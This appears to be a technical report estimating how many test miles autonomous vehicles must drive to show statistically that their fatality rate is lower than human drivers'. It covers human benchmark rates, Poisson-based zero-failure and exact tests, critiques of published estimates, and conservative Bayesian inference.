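# Test Mileage Needed to Show That Autonomous Vehicles Have a Lower Fatality Rate Than Human Drivers

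## The human fatality rate and how rare deaths are counted

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving within the conditions it was designed for. Developers, regulators and insurers want to know whether AVs cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Finding out by driving AVs and counting the deaths takes at least hundreds of millions of miles, and often billions, because road deaths are so rare per mile. The figure depends on the human fatality rate used for comparison, called the benchmark, and on what the analyst assumes about the AV.

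The fatality rate is usually measured in deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. A vehicle mile is one vehicle travelling one mile, regardless of how many people are in it. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counts traffic deaths. According to its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), about 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, a rate of 1.10. NHTSA's press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (10 November 2026) estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

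The first-half rate of 1.02 is about 3% lower than the 1.05 recorded in the first half of 2025. Comparing it with 1.10 would overstate the drop, because the US road fatality rate is lower in the first half of the year than in the second.

In the best-known study of the mileage question, RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock divided the 32,719 deaths of 2013 by roughly 3 trillion miles of driving and got 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. (A later table, in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for the First Half of 2025*, gives 1.10 for the same year.) Their arithmetic carries over to 2025 almost unchanged, but only by chance, because the rate changed considerably in between. It rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, when people drove 11% fewer miles but more of them died, and peaked at 1.38 in 2021 (TRIP, *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis*,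 2026). It has changed even more over longer periods, falling from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.73 in 1994. Kalra and Paddock credit much of the decline since 1994 to better vehicle design and call the human benchmark a moving target. If a fleet needs ten years to collect its miles, the human rate it is compared with may change in that time.

Even for a single period, the number of deaths depends on who counts. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, reports 18,460 deaths for the same six months in which NHTSA counts 16,750. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade outlet, gives the Council's corresponding rate as 1.12. Both counts can be right because they use different definitions. NHTSA includes a death only if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, allows a full year and adds deaths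 away from public traffic. The definitions alone put the totals 10% apart, as large as some of the safety improvements that people hope to detect.

### Why there is no single human rate

The fatality rate varies most visibly by place. NHTSA's state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, with California at 1.11, Texas at 1.21 and Arizona at 1.50. Pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles made up 31% of urban deaths in 2024 but only 9% of rural ones, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). An AV fleet that drives only on city streets therefore faces a different mix of dangers than human drivers face nationally. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, advises against national benchmarks for this reason and adjusts local ones to the areas where its cars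 drive.

The fatality rate also depends on the type of vehicle. TRIP puts the 2024 rate at 28 deaths per 100 million miles for motorcyclists and 0.78 for people in passenger cars. Motorcycles account for only about 0.7% of the miles, but excluding motorcyclist deaths and motorcycle mileage lowers the 2024 national rate from 1.19 to about 1.01. Kalra and Paddock point out that AVs would need more test miles to beat this lower benchmark. They included motorcycles because AVs might one day replace all kinds of travel and might make the roads safer for motorcyclists in the meantime. That is reasonable for a question about the whole country, but it seems a poor choice for judging whether a robotaxi drives better than a person in an ordinary car.

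Crashes involving a driver or motorcycle rider over the legal alcohol limit accounted for 30% of deaths in 2024, or 0.36 per 100 million miles. The rate for sober drivers is somewhat higher than the 0.83 left after subtracting this from 1.19, because the subtraction removes the deaths in those crashes but not the miles people drive drunk. The exact rate is unknown because there is no good count of those miles. Waymo gives this as one reason why it compares its cars with all drivers instead of unimpaired ones. Alcohol is only part of the problem. Of the passenger-vehicle drivers in fatal crashes in 2024, 43% were speeding, drunk or not wearing a seat belt.

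Vehicle age raises the same difficulty. Of the 22,713 people who died inside passenger vehicles in 2024, 14,183 were in vehicles at least ten years old. These counts do not give a fatality rate for old or new vehicles without the miles each group drove. Still, newer vehicles generally have better safety features, so an AV built on a new car has some advantage over the average human-driven car that does not come from its software. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the public mileage data that Waymo uses are annual averages and cannot correct for time of day. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) lists driving environment, vehicle age and definitions of severity as the reasons why national crash rates often make bad comparisons.

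The right human fatality rate depends on the question. Estimating whether the country would have fewer deaths if AVs replaced today's driving requires a rate that covers all drivers, including drunk drivers and people in old cars, weighted towards the places where the AVs would go. If the question is whether a particular AV is safer than a sober adult in a new car, the relevant rate is lower, and no one has measured it well.

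### Deaths, fatal crashes and vehicles

A second source of confusion is the thing counted. One fatal crash can kill several people, and it can involve several vehicles. NHTSA's counts for 2024, divided by the 3,294 billion miles that Americans drove that year, give three different rates:

| Outcome, United States, 2024 | Count | Per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 39,254 | 1.19 |
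| Fatal crashes | 36,297 | 1.10 |
| Vehicles involved in fatal crashes | 55,620 | 1.69 |

Only the first of these is the fatality rate. The others are also good measures, but using one measure for the AV and another for human drivers makes the comparison misleading.

Waymo illustrates the problem with two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then crash into each other. Together they have driven 200 miles, with one crash and two crashed vehicles, so the rate is 0.5 crashes per 100 miles but 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Now suppose an AV travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet. The fleet's record includes only the AV's miles, so its rate is 1 crash per 100 miles. Compared with the human figure of 0.5, this makes the AV look twice as dangerous, even though each human driver also crashed once in 100 miles. The doubling comes entirely from comparing a crash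 rate with a vehicle rate.

The example also applies to deaths. If one person dies in each collision, the human population has 0.5 deaths per 100 miles and the AV fleet has 1, although an individual human driver and the AV were equally likely to be in a fatal crash. So if an analyst counts every death in any crash that involves an AV and divides by the AV's own miles, the national rate of 1.19 is too strict a benchmark. The matching human figure would count each death once for every vehicle in the crash. It cannot be lower than the 1.69 in the table, because each vehicle in a fatal crash would add at least one death to the count.

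Deaths are counted more reliably than injuries because the authorities record nearly all of them, and NHTSA's fatality database is a census. Injuries are far more common, at 74 per 100 million miles in 2024, so they give an analyst more events to work with, but by the NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites, about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

### The Poisson process

To turn a rate into a statement about chance, statisticians usually treat fatal events as a Poisson process, a model in which events occur independently at a constant average rate per mile. Call the rate λ (the Greek letter lambda) and the distance n. The expected number of events is λn, and the probability of exactly k events is

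P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, with 0! equal to 1. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). It is easy to see where this comes from. If the chance of a death in any one mile is λ, the chance of getting through that mile without one is 1 − λ, and the chance of getting through n miles in a row is (1 − λ)^n. When λ is tiny, that is practically the same as e^(−λn).

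At the 2025 human fatality rate, 100 million miles of driving would result in 1.10 deaths on average. The chance of no deaths is e^(−1.10), or 33%. The chance of exactly one is 37%, of two 20%, and of three or more about 10%. The chance of no deaths would be 11% for a fleet with twice the human fatality rate and 58% for a fleet with half the human rate. Having no deaths over this distance is therefore only mildly encouraging, since it could plausibly happen at any of these three rates.

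The Poisson model is an approximation. It fits fatal crashes better than deaths because deaths in the same crash are not independent, but the difference is small, with 39,254 deaths in 36,297 crashes. Although the model assumes a constant rate, highways and city streets can have different rates, and the total will still follow the Poisson formula as long as the mix of roads stays the same.

Under the model, a count typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. For a national total near 36,640, that is 191 deaths, or half a percent, so chance has little effect on the national benchmark. It has a larger effect in small states. Rhode Island's deaths fell from 52 in 2024 to an estimated 37 in 2025, and its rate fell from 0.68 to 0.47, but two years with identical underlying danger would commonly differ by nine or ten deaths. Relative to the expected count,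 chance variation is far larger still for an AV fleet that expects one death.

### What an upper confidence bound means

Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death. Its observed rate is zero, which nobody should believe is its true rate. A more useful question is how high the true rate could be before such a record became surprising. An upper confidence bound answers it. For 95% confidence, the analyst raises λ until the chance of a record this good falls to 5%. With no deaths this means solving e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λn = 3.00. The bound is therefore 3.0 deaths per 100 million miles, about 2.7 times the human rate. Had the fleet seen one death, the 3.00 would become 4.74, and with two deaths 6.30. (RAND's much-quoted 275 million miles without a death is the distance at which the bound comes down to 1.09.)

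*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles for a fleet with no deaths in 7.14 million miles. The bound should be 42 per 100 million miles, because 3.00 divided by 7.14 million is 0.42 per *million*. The wrong unit makes a short record seem to prove the fleet far safer than human drivers, but this record cannot exclude a rate 38 times the human one.

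If many fleets were tested and a 95% upper confidence bound computed for each, the bound would fall below the fleet's true fatality rate in at most 5% of the tests. A bound below the human rate therefore does not mean that the vehicle has a 95% probability of being safer. Kalra and Paddock explain in a footnote that the bound is random only until the data are collected. After that, the true rate either lies under it or does not, so statisticians speak of confidence rather than probability.

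A test's confidence level can differ greatly from the probability that a vehicle that passes is safer than human drivers. In a hypothetical group of 100 AV designs, 10 have half the human fatality rate and 90 have exactly the human rate. Each has to complete a test without a death, and the test is long enough that a design with the human rate passes only 5% of the time. Four or five of the 90 therefore pass by luck. A design with half the human rate passes 22% of the time, so about two of the 10 pass. The test supports a claim of 95% confidence that each passing design is safer than human drivers, yet only about a third of them are. If 90 of the 100 designs had half the human rate, about 98% of those that passed would be safer, with the same test and confidence level. The probability that a passing vehicle is safer therefore depends on how likely it was to be safer before the test.

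All of these calculations hold λ fixed while the miles accumulate, but developers update an AV's software as they find faults. The methods for calculating the required mileage differ in whether they hold the failure rate constant or let it fall with those updates.

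## Mileage needed when the failure rate is constant

### A test with no deaths

If a developer freezes the software before a test begins, the fatality rate λ stays the same throughout, and the equation behind the upper confidence bound also gives the length of a test. The developer sets λ to the benchmark instead of solving for it, and looks for the distance n at which e^(−λn) falls to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level. That gives

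n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

where ln is the natural logarithm. At C = 95% the top of the fraction is 2.996. The benchmark that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, is 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, and the division gives 275 million miles.

This is a zero-failure test, which succeeds only if no event occurs in a fixed number of miles. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the formula is also in ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that come from the limits of a vehicle's design rather than from broken parts. In the RAND report, Kalra and Paddock started from the chance R of driving a single mile without a fatal event and wrote n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R). The two versions differ only in how they treat two fatal events in the same mile, which makes no practical difference at these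 rates.

With the 2025 human rate of 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles. It rises to 294 million at 1.02, the rate for the first half of 2026, because a lower human rate takes more miles to beat. The 2025 state rates give a much wider range, from 188 million miles in New Mexico to 637 million in Rhode Island. At 1.10, 50% confidence requires 63 million miles and 99% requires 419 million. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components. That seems far too lax for a whole vehicle, since half of all designs that are only as safe as human drivers would pass.

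Zero-failure tests are short, but good vehicles often fail them. An AV with a fifth of the human fatality rate passes the test at 95% confidence only 55% of the time. To have an even chance of passing, an AV needs a fatality rate about 77% below the human rate.

If a fleet has one death at 200 million miles, the test does not allow the developer to keep driving until the record looks good again. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, each extension gives a bad vehicle another chance to pass. A vehicle exactly at the human rate has a 5% chance of passing at 272 million miles. If the developer may respond to one death by continuing to 431 million miles, the distance for a test that allowed one death from the start, the chance of passing rises to 7.6%. Allowing a further extension to 572 million miles after a second death raises it to 9.4%. Sequential tests avoid this problem by fixing the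 stopping points in advance and setting stricter limits at each.

### Estimating the rate and showing an improvement

Since no real AV will be perfect, Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive to measure its fatality rate to a given precision. If the fleet has x deaths, the standard deviation of the count is about √x, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x either side of the estimate, or 1.96/√x as a share of it. For a precision of 20%, x must be (1.96/0.20)², or 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

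The number of deaths needed depends only on the desired precision, so a safer fleet has to drive more miles to reach it. Measuring an AV fatality rate that is a fifth of the 2025 human rate to within 20% would take about 44 billion miles. Measuring the human rate to within 5% takes 1,537 deaths and 140 billion miles. Few decisions need that much precision. A regulator can learn that an AV is safer than human drivers without knowing its rate to within even 20%.

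The other question, how far a fleet must drive to show a given improvement, is closer to what regulators want to know. The answer depends on power, the probability that a test detects an improvement of a given size when it is real. If λ_H is the human rate and λ_AV the rate expected of the AV, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ_AV × [(z₁ + z₂) / (λ_H − λ_AV)]²

Here z₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, while z₂ is 0 for 50% power and 0.842 for 80% power. An AV with a fatality rate 20% below 1.09 has a rate of 0.872. These values give a required distance of 5.0 billion miles for 50% power and 11.3 billion for 80%. At 5.0 billion miles, the expected result is exactly at the threshold for passing, so random variation makes the AV fail the test about half the time.

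The main results change little with the newest human rates:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | 1.09 (2013) | 1.10 (2025) | 1.02 (first half of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate below the benchmark, no deaths | 275 million | 272 million | 294 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 9.4 billion |
| 20% improvement, 50% power | 5.0 billion | 4.9 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 20% improvement, 80% power | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 12.1 billion |

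The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so small improvements take enormous distances to show. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, which they call "almost ludicrous".

They also converted miles into years, but those figures deserve less weight than the mileages. They imagined a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and 400 years to drive 8.8 billion. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), an exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Jones calls the 400 years "just silly". With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance takes 14 years. Jones is right that the years depend on an arbitrary fleet size, but a bigger fleet does not reduce the number of people at risk.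 If the fleet's fatality rate equals the human one, about 96 people die during those 8.8 billion miles whether they take 14 years or 400, so it is hard to call this a test before release.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The formulas for precision and improvement approximate the Poisson distribution with the normal distribution. After x deaths, the approximate upper bound on the expected number of deaths is x + 1.645√x. For 30 deaths this gives 39.0, close to the exact Poisson value of 40.7. For one death it gives 2.6, but the exact value is 4.7. With no deaths the bound is zero, which would imply a fatality rate of zero no matter how few miles the fleet had driven.

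Kalra and Paddock say the approximation is suitable when the expected number of failures is above 30. Their worked examples meet this condition, with about 43 expected deaths in the 5-billion-mile test and 99 in the 11-billion-mile test. At 80% power, however, the condition holds only for improvements below about 31%, while their curves extend to improvements above 90%.

At an improvement of 80%, the formula gives 177 million miles, which must be too low. Even a record with no deaths supports the claim only after 275 million miles. A vehicle no safer than human drivers has a 14% chance of completing 177 million miles without a death, so no result over that distance can give 95% confidence.

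*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) has the same fault. It applies RAND's method to a fleet with one death and gets 243 million miles, again less than the distance required with no deaths. A fleet with the human fatality rate would have at most one death in 243 million miles about 26% of the time, but a test at 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

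The remedy is to use the Poisson distribution directly. For a test that allows up to k deaths, the analyst adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, …, k deaths for a vehicle at the benchmark and lengthens the test until the sum falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) × [1 + λn + (λn)²/2! + … + (λn)^k/k!] = 0.05

The same sum gives the power when the AV's expected rate replaces the benchmark. For an AV that is 80% safer than the 1.09 benchmark, a test that allows no deaths has 55% power, and a test that allows one has 75%. Allowing two raises the power to 87% but requires 578 million miles, more than three times the distance given by the normal formula. Because the exact distances are longer, Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that their fleet could not drive far enough still holds.

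### Exact mileages

The next table uses the 2025 rate of 1.10. Each test has 95% confidence, so an AV with exactly the human rate has a 5% chance of passing it. The last four columns give the chance that a safer AV passes.

| Deaths allowed | Miles (millions) | 20% safer | 50% safer | 80% safer | 90% safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 9% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 431 | 11% | 31% | 75% | 92% |
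| 2 | 572 | 12% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 705 | 13% | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 4 | 832 | 15% | 52% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5 | 956 | 16% | 57% | 98% | over 99% |

The first death adds 159 million miles to the test, and later ones add somewhat less. How much the extra distance raises the chance of passing depends almost entirely on how safe the AV is. Going from 272 to 572 million miles raises the chance from 55% to 87% for an AV that is 80% safer than human drivers, but only from 9% to 12% for one that is 20% safer. Even after nearly a billion miles, the 20% safer AV would fail the test five times out of six.

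These are the shortest exact tests that reach at least 80% power, next to the normal formula's answers:

| Improvement over 1.10 | Normal formula | Exact test | Deaths allowed | Power of exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.2 billion | 12.8 billion | 121 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.12 billion | 1.77 billion | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 176 million | 572 million | 2 | 87% |
| 90% | 69 million | 431 million | 1 | 92% |

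An AV that is 20% safer than human drivers needs 22 times the test mileage of one that is 80% safer. "Billions of miles" is therefore a fair summary only for small and moderate improvements. A developer with good reason to expect a very large improvement can plan for a few hundred million miles, although that reason does not count as evidence in the test. Passing the test shows, at 95% confidence, only that the AV's fatality rate is below the human rate, not that the AV is 80% safer.

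Kalra and Paddock mention non-inferiority tests, which check only whether the AV is at most slightly worse than a human driver. If regulators would tolerate a rate up to 20% above the human one, an AV that is really 20% safer would need about 3.6 billion miles for 80% power instead of 12.8 billion. It would need fewer miles because its rate would be further below the limit. Statistics cannot determine whether the public would accept that limit.

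### Other constant-rate estimates

Published estimates range from millions of miles to hundreds of billions, mostly because researchers were answering different questions. In the 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua took the human rate as one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They expected society to demand a rate a thousand times lower, one per billion hours, which gave them 30 billion miles.

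Their argument rests on a lemma. If an accident has probability p in each hour, the chance of seeing none in 1/p hours is at least e^(−2), or 13.5%. A test of that length therefore cannot reliably distinguish a system that has such accidents from one that never does. The lemma shows that 1/p hours are too few, so 30 billion miles is better read as a minimum than as the length of an adequate test. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence takes three times as much, about 90 billion miles. (All Americans together drive that far in ten days.)

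The estimate of 30 million miles to match human drivers is much too low. It assumes one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, or 3.3 per 100 million miles, which is three times the actual human rate. Correcting the rate triples the distance, and requiring 95% confidence triples it again, to 272 million miles.

Germany's roads are safer, so the test there must be longer. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, used the 2019 rate of 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres, which requires a zero-failure test of about 750 million kilometres, or 465 million miles. They assumed that people would want autonomous vehicles to be 10 to 100 times safer than that, which lengthens the test to between 4.7 and 47 billion miles. They give little justification for this factor, although it accounts for most of the required mileage.

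Germany had 3,375 fatal crashes in 709 billion kilometres of driving in 2012, or one every 210 million kilometres. To have an even chance of passing (50% power), a car with half that fatal crash rate needs a test that allows up to four fatal crashes and covers 1.9 billion kilometres (1.2 billion miles). On German motorways, which had one fatal crash every 662 million kilometres, the same test takes 6.1 billion kilometres. Proving that automation saves lives is therefore especially hard on motorways, even though they may be the easiest roads to automate.

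Young (2020) seems to disagree most sharply, concluding in *Automated Driving System Safety* that "only millions" of miles are typically required. Young correctly rejects the normal distribution as inaccurate for small counts, but is mostly wrong to blame it for the billions of miles in the estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo. Mobileye's lemma does not use the normal distribution, and neither does RAND's figure of 275 million miles. Where RAND did use it, the approximation made the required distance too short, and the exact test for a 20% improvement still takes 12.8 billion miles.

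Young's distances are shorter because they are the miles at which a record with few or no fatal crashes would pass, and Young does not require that an AV of a stated quality would usually achieve such a record. "Millions" can also include hundreds of millions. Young's method, mid-P, counts only half the probability of the observed result. With no deaths and a precisely known benchmark, solving ½e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives 209 million miles at a rate of 1.10. This is shorter than 272 million miles because the guarantee is weaker, since a vehicle no better than human drivers passes the test 10% of the time. For Sweden, where the human fatal crash rate is very low, Young's figure is 1.9 billion miles.

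### Objections to counting deaths per mile

One objection to this calculation is that it should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, because the number of people who die in a crash depends on how many were in the vehicles. This is reasonable, but at 2024 rates it only lengthens a zero-failure test from 252 million to 272 million miles. If the record includes every fatal crash that involves one of the fleet's vehicles, however, the comparable human rate is 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and the required distance falls to 177 million miles.

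A stronger objection is that tests should count crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) suggests this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, since seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in crashes when the driver is a computer. Bishop estimates from RAND's graph that this would take about one million miles, which 100 cars could drive in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's own figures are 1.6 million miles without a reported crash, or 3.9 million without a reported injury. Showing a 20% improvement over human drivers would still take 65 million miles for crashes and 161 million for injuries.

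The argument needs a link between the common event and the rare one. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 makes this link by multiplying the rate of a hazardous behaviour by the probabilities that it meets a dangerous situation, that nobody can then control it, and that the harm is severe. US drivers in 2024 had about one death for every 62 injuries. If that ratio also held for AVs, an analyst could convert a limit on the death rate into a limit on the injury rate and test the injury limit in about 4 million miles. But at the human fatality rate, only 0.05 deaths are expected in 4 million miles, so the test would provide almost no evidence about whether the ratio holds for AVs.

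An AV with 80% fewer injuries than human drivers would have as high a fatality rate as theirs only if its ratio of deaths to injuries were five times as high. That is hard to imagine in ordinary city driving, so a large reduction in injuries is real evidence of fewer deaths. If the AV had only 20% fewer injuries, a ratio 25% higher would be enough to cancel the improvement. Rare failures at high speed are more worrying. Gottschalk and colleagues note that fatal accidents involving automated driving features have begun in situations that a person would not have considered dangerous. A fault of that kind could add deaths while barely changing the injury count.

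Another criticism is that miles are a poor measure of driving difficulty. In 2015, interstate highways carried about a quarter of US traffic but had only about 12% of fatal crashes, so their rate per mile was roughly half the national average. A fleet that drives only on interstates and is exactly as dangerous as the human drivers there would pass a zero-failure test against the national rate 24% of the time instead of 5%. Counting hours would help because interstate traffic is faster. If it moves twice as fast as other traffic, the interstate fatal crash rate is about 80% of the rate elsewhere per hour, compared with 40% per mile. Keeping miles and using an interstate benchmark is simpler, but the test then needs about 570 million miles.

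Jones objects that the human driver may be at fault when an AV and a human-driven car collide. The comparison is still unbiased as long as the benchmark also includes crashes that other people caused, but including those crashes limits how much safer the AV can appear. If half of a vehicle's fatal crashes would happen however well it drove, a faultless AV would have only 50% fewer than a human driver, and showing that with at least 80% power takes 1.77 billion miles. Counting only crashes that the vehicle's own driver caused, for both AVs and humans, would shorten the test but would require assigning blame consistently.

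Some critics would also remove drunk and reckless drivers from the human rate, since nobody would accept a machine that drove like them. There is a good moral case for this, but it lowers the benchmark and so increases the required mileage. Another reply to the whole argument is that a company can ground a dangerous fleet at once, whereas no recall can fix a bad human driver's habits. Grounding limits the harm only after somebody notices the danger, and a fleet five times as deadly as human drivers would cover 18 million miles, on average, before its first death.

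### What the model assumes

The constant-rate model assumes that the software does not change, but all AV developers update theirs. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the experience before it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the strict view that changing a single line of planning code means restarting the mileage count. Under that rule, a developer with weekly updates would need to drive 272 million miles every week, which would take about 65,000 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

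Pooling the miles of all versions avoids the restart, but the result then describes an average of past versions. If the updates have made the vehicle safer, the average is worse than the current car and the test demands more miles than it should. A bad update has the opposite effect. Imagine a fleet that drives 250 million miles with a fifth of the human fatality rate and then receives an update that makes it twice as deadly as human drivers. It still has about a 35% chance of reaching 272 million miles without a death, and its record would appear to support a car that should not be on the road. (The reliability-growth methods later in the report model such changes instead of ignoring them.)

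Zhao and colleagues partly defend the assumption of a constant failure rate. If a simple, separately verified safety system catches most of the main software's errors, the overall failure rate may stay nearly constant while the main software changes. They call this a first approximation because an update can also alter which errors the safety system has to catch.

Deaths may also not be independent. One faulty map or software release may reach every car in a fleet overnight and cause a cluster of deaths. If deaths came in groups of three at the same overall rate, the groups would be a third as frequent as the deaths. A fleet at the human rate would then have a 37% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death, and the same confidence would require a test of 817 million miles. Clustering always lengthens the zero-failure test, because it makes a clean record more likely for a given fatality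 rate. Nobody knows how much deaths cluster in AV fleets, and a handful of deaths is too few to estimate it well.

The test roads must also resemble the roads where the AV will work. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn about "low value" miles on empty roads, which a company can accumulate cheaply without learning how its vehicle handles traffic. If a test includes many such miles, the calculated distance is too short. A fleet that tests mainly in dense traffic or bad weather may drive further than it needs to, or fail a test that it would have passed on ordinary routes. A representative sample also stops being representative when the service moves to another city. A developer can adjust the benchmark for a known mix of roads, but the adjustment provides no information about conditions in which the fleet has hardly driven.

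Finally, the calculations treat the human fatality rate as known. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that this makes their distances too short, and they recommend a two-sample test, which also accounts for chance in the human record. Even for Rhode Island, with only 37 deaths, this test raises the zero-failure distance by just 4%, from 637 to 664 million miles. For the whole country, the increase is negligible.

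Real changes in the benchmark matter more. At the 2021 human rate of 1.38, a developer would have planned a zero-failure test of 217 million miles. By 2025 the rate had fallen to 1.10, and that test would have been 55 million miles too short. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. An inflated benchmark makes the required distance look shorter than it is, and the error is largest when the improvement is small. Suppose the published rate is 1.10 but the right one for the fleet's roads is 1.00. An AV with a rate of 0.88 would look 20% better than human drivers but would be only 12% better. By RAND's formula, showing this advantage with 80% power would take 37.8 billion miles instead of 11.2 billion.

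Most violations of these assumptions increase the mileage needed, though steady software improvement and unusually hard test routes can reduce it. In a reply that Jones quotes, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini grants that the assumptions are normally wrong but still thinks the calculation is useful, because if a fleet's mileage is too small to support a claim even when nothing changes, the claim is overoptimistic. Strigini's main disagreement with RAND is that the constant-rate test assumes no initial confidence in an AV's safety, although nobody would put one on the road without precautions that already give some confidence.

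## Mileage needed when there is evidence from before the road test

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and nuclear plants had long wondered how much their earlier confidence in a system could shorten its test, and the answers in two 1993 papers were discouraging.

### The limits stated in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer who knows almost nothing about a system should conclude from a long run without failures. They began by treating every failure rate λ as equally likely. A run of length t₀ without a failure then reduces the weight on each rate by the factor e^(−λt₀), so high rates lose the most. Averaging over all the rates, the probability of a further run of length t without a failure is

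P = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a death would have only a 50% chance of driving another 275 million without one.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with some faith in the developer's methods. This observer wants to be 50% confident that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. In one of their examples, the observer must already be 46% confident before the test to reach 50% after it, so the test adds only four percentage points.

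In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered flight software with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take 1.14 million years with a single unit and 114 years with 10,000 units.

Matching human drivers is much easier than that. At the 2025 rate, people drive about 91 million miles per death, or 3 million hours at 30 miles per hour. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would cover that distance in two weeks. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours, and human driving falls just short of that. An AV 100 times safer than human drivers, which some developers aim for, would be well within the ultrareliable range.

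### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian methods combine test results with earlier evidence. They start from a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called the prior, and update it with the data. When the data contain no deaths, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can justify that shape in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only a partial belief. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits this belief.

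Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied CBI to AVs, and Zhao and colleagues extended the work in 2020. Their zero-death calculation uses five quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the developer's target for the fatality rate, in deaths per mile.
- θ (theta) is the assessor's probability, before the road test, that the AV meets the target.
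- p is the rate that the assessor wants to show the AV does not exceed, such as the human rate.
- c is the confidence required in that claim.
- n is the number of miles without a death.

The first step is to find the worst prior. A vehicle with fatality rate x has a clean record with probability e^(−xn), which falls as x rises. The worst prior therefore puts all of the probability θ at ε, where a good vehicle is least likely to have a clean record, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a bad vehicle is most likely to have one.

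Before the test, the odds that the vehicle is good are θ/(1 − θ). The clean record multiplies them by e^(−εn)/e^(−pn), which is e^((p−ε)n). The assessor needs the result to reach c/(1 − c), and taking logarithms gives

n = [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues used RAND's human rate, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and set ε to a hundredth of p. For 95% confidence, the first logarithm is 2.944. With a 90% prior belief, the second is 2.197, and dividing the difference of 0.747 by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. With a 10% prior belief, the second logarithm is −2.197, which gives 476 million miles. The zero-failure test requires 275 million miles, which is between these two distances.

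The next table shows the formula's results for other beliefs and targets. Each entry is the number of miles, in millions, that the AV must drive without a death to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

| Prior belief that the AV meets its target | Target: 100 times safer | 10 times safer | Twice as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 | 76 | 137 |
| 80% | 144 | 159 | 286 |
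| 50% | 273 | 300 | 540 |
| 10% | 476 | 524 | 943 |

The strength of the belief affects the required mileage much more than the target safety level does. Someone who is 90% sure that an AV is 10 times safer than human drivers needs only 7 million more miles than someone who is 90% sure that it is 100 times safer. Someone who is 95% sure needs no miles, because the prior belief already equals the required confidence.

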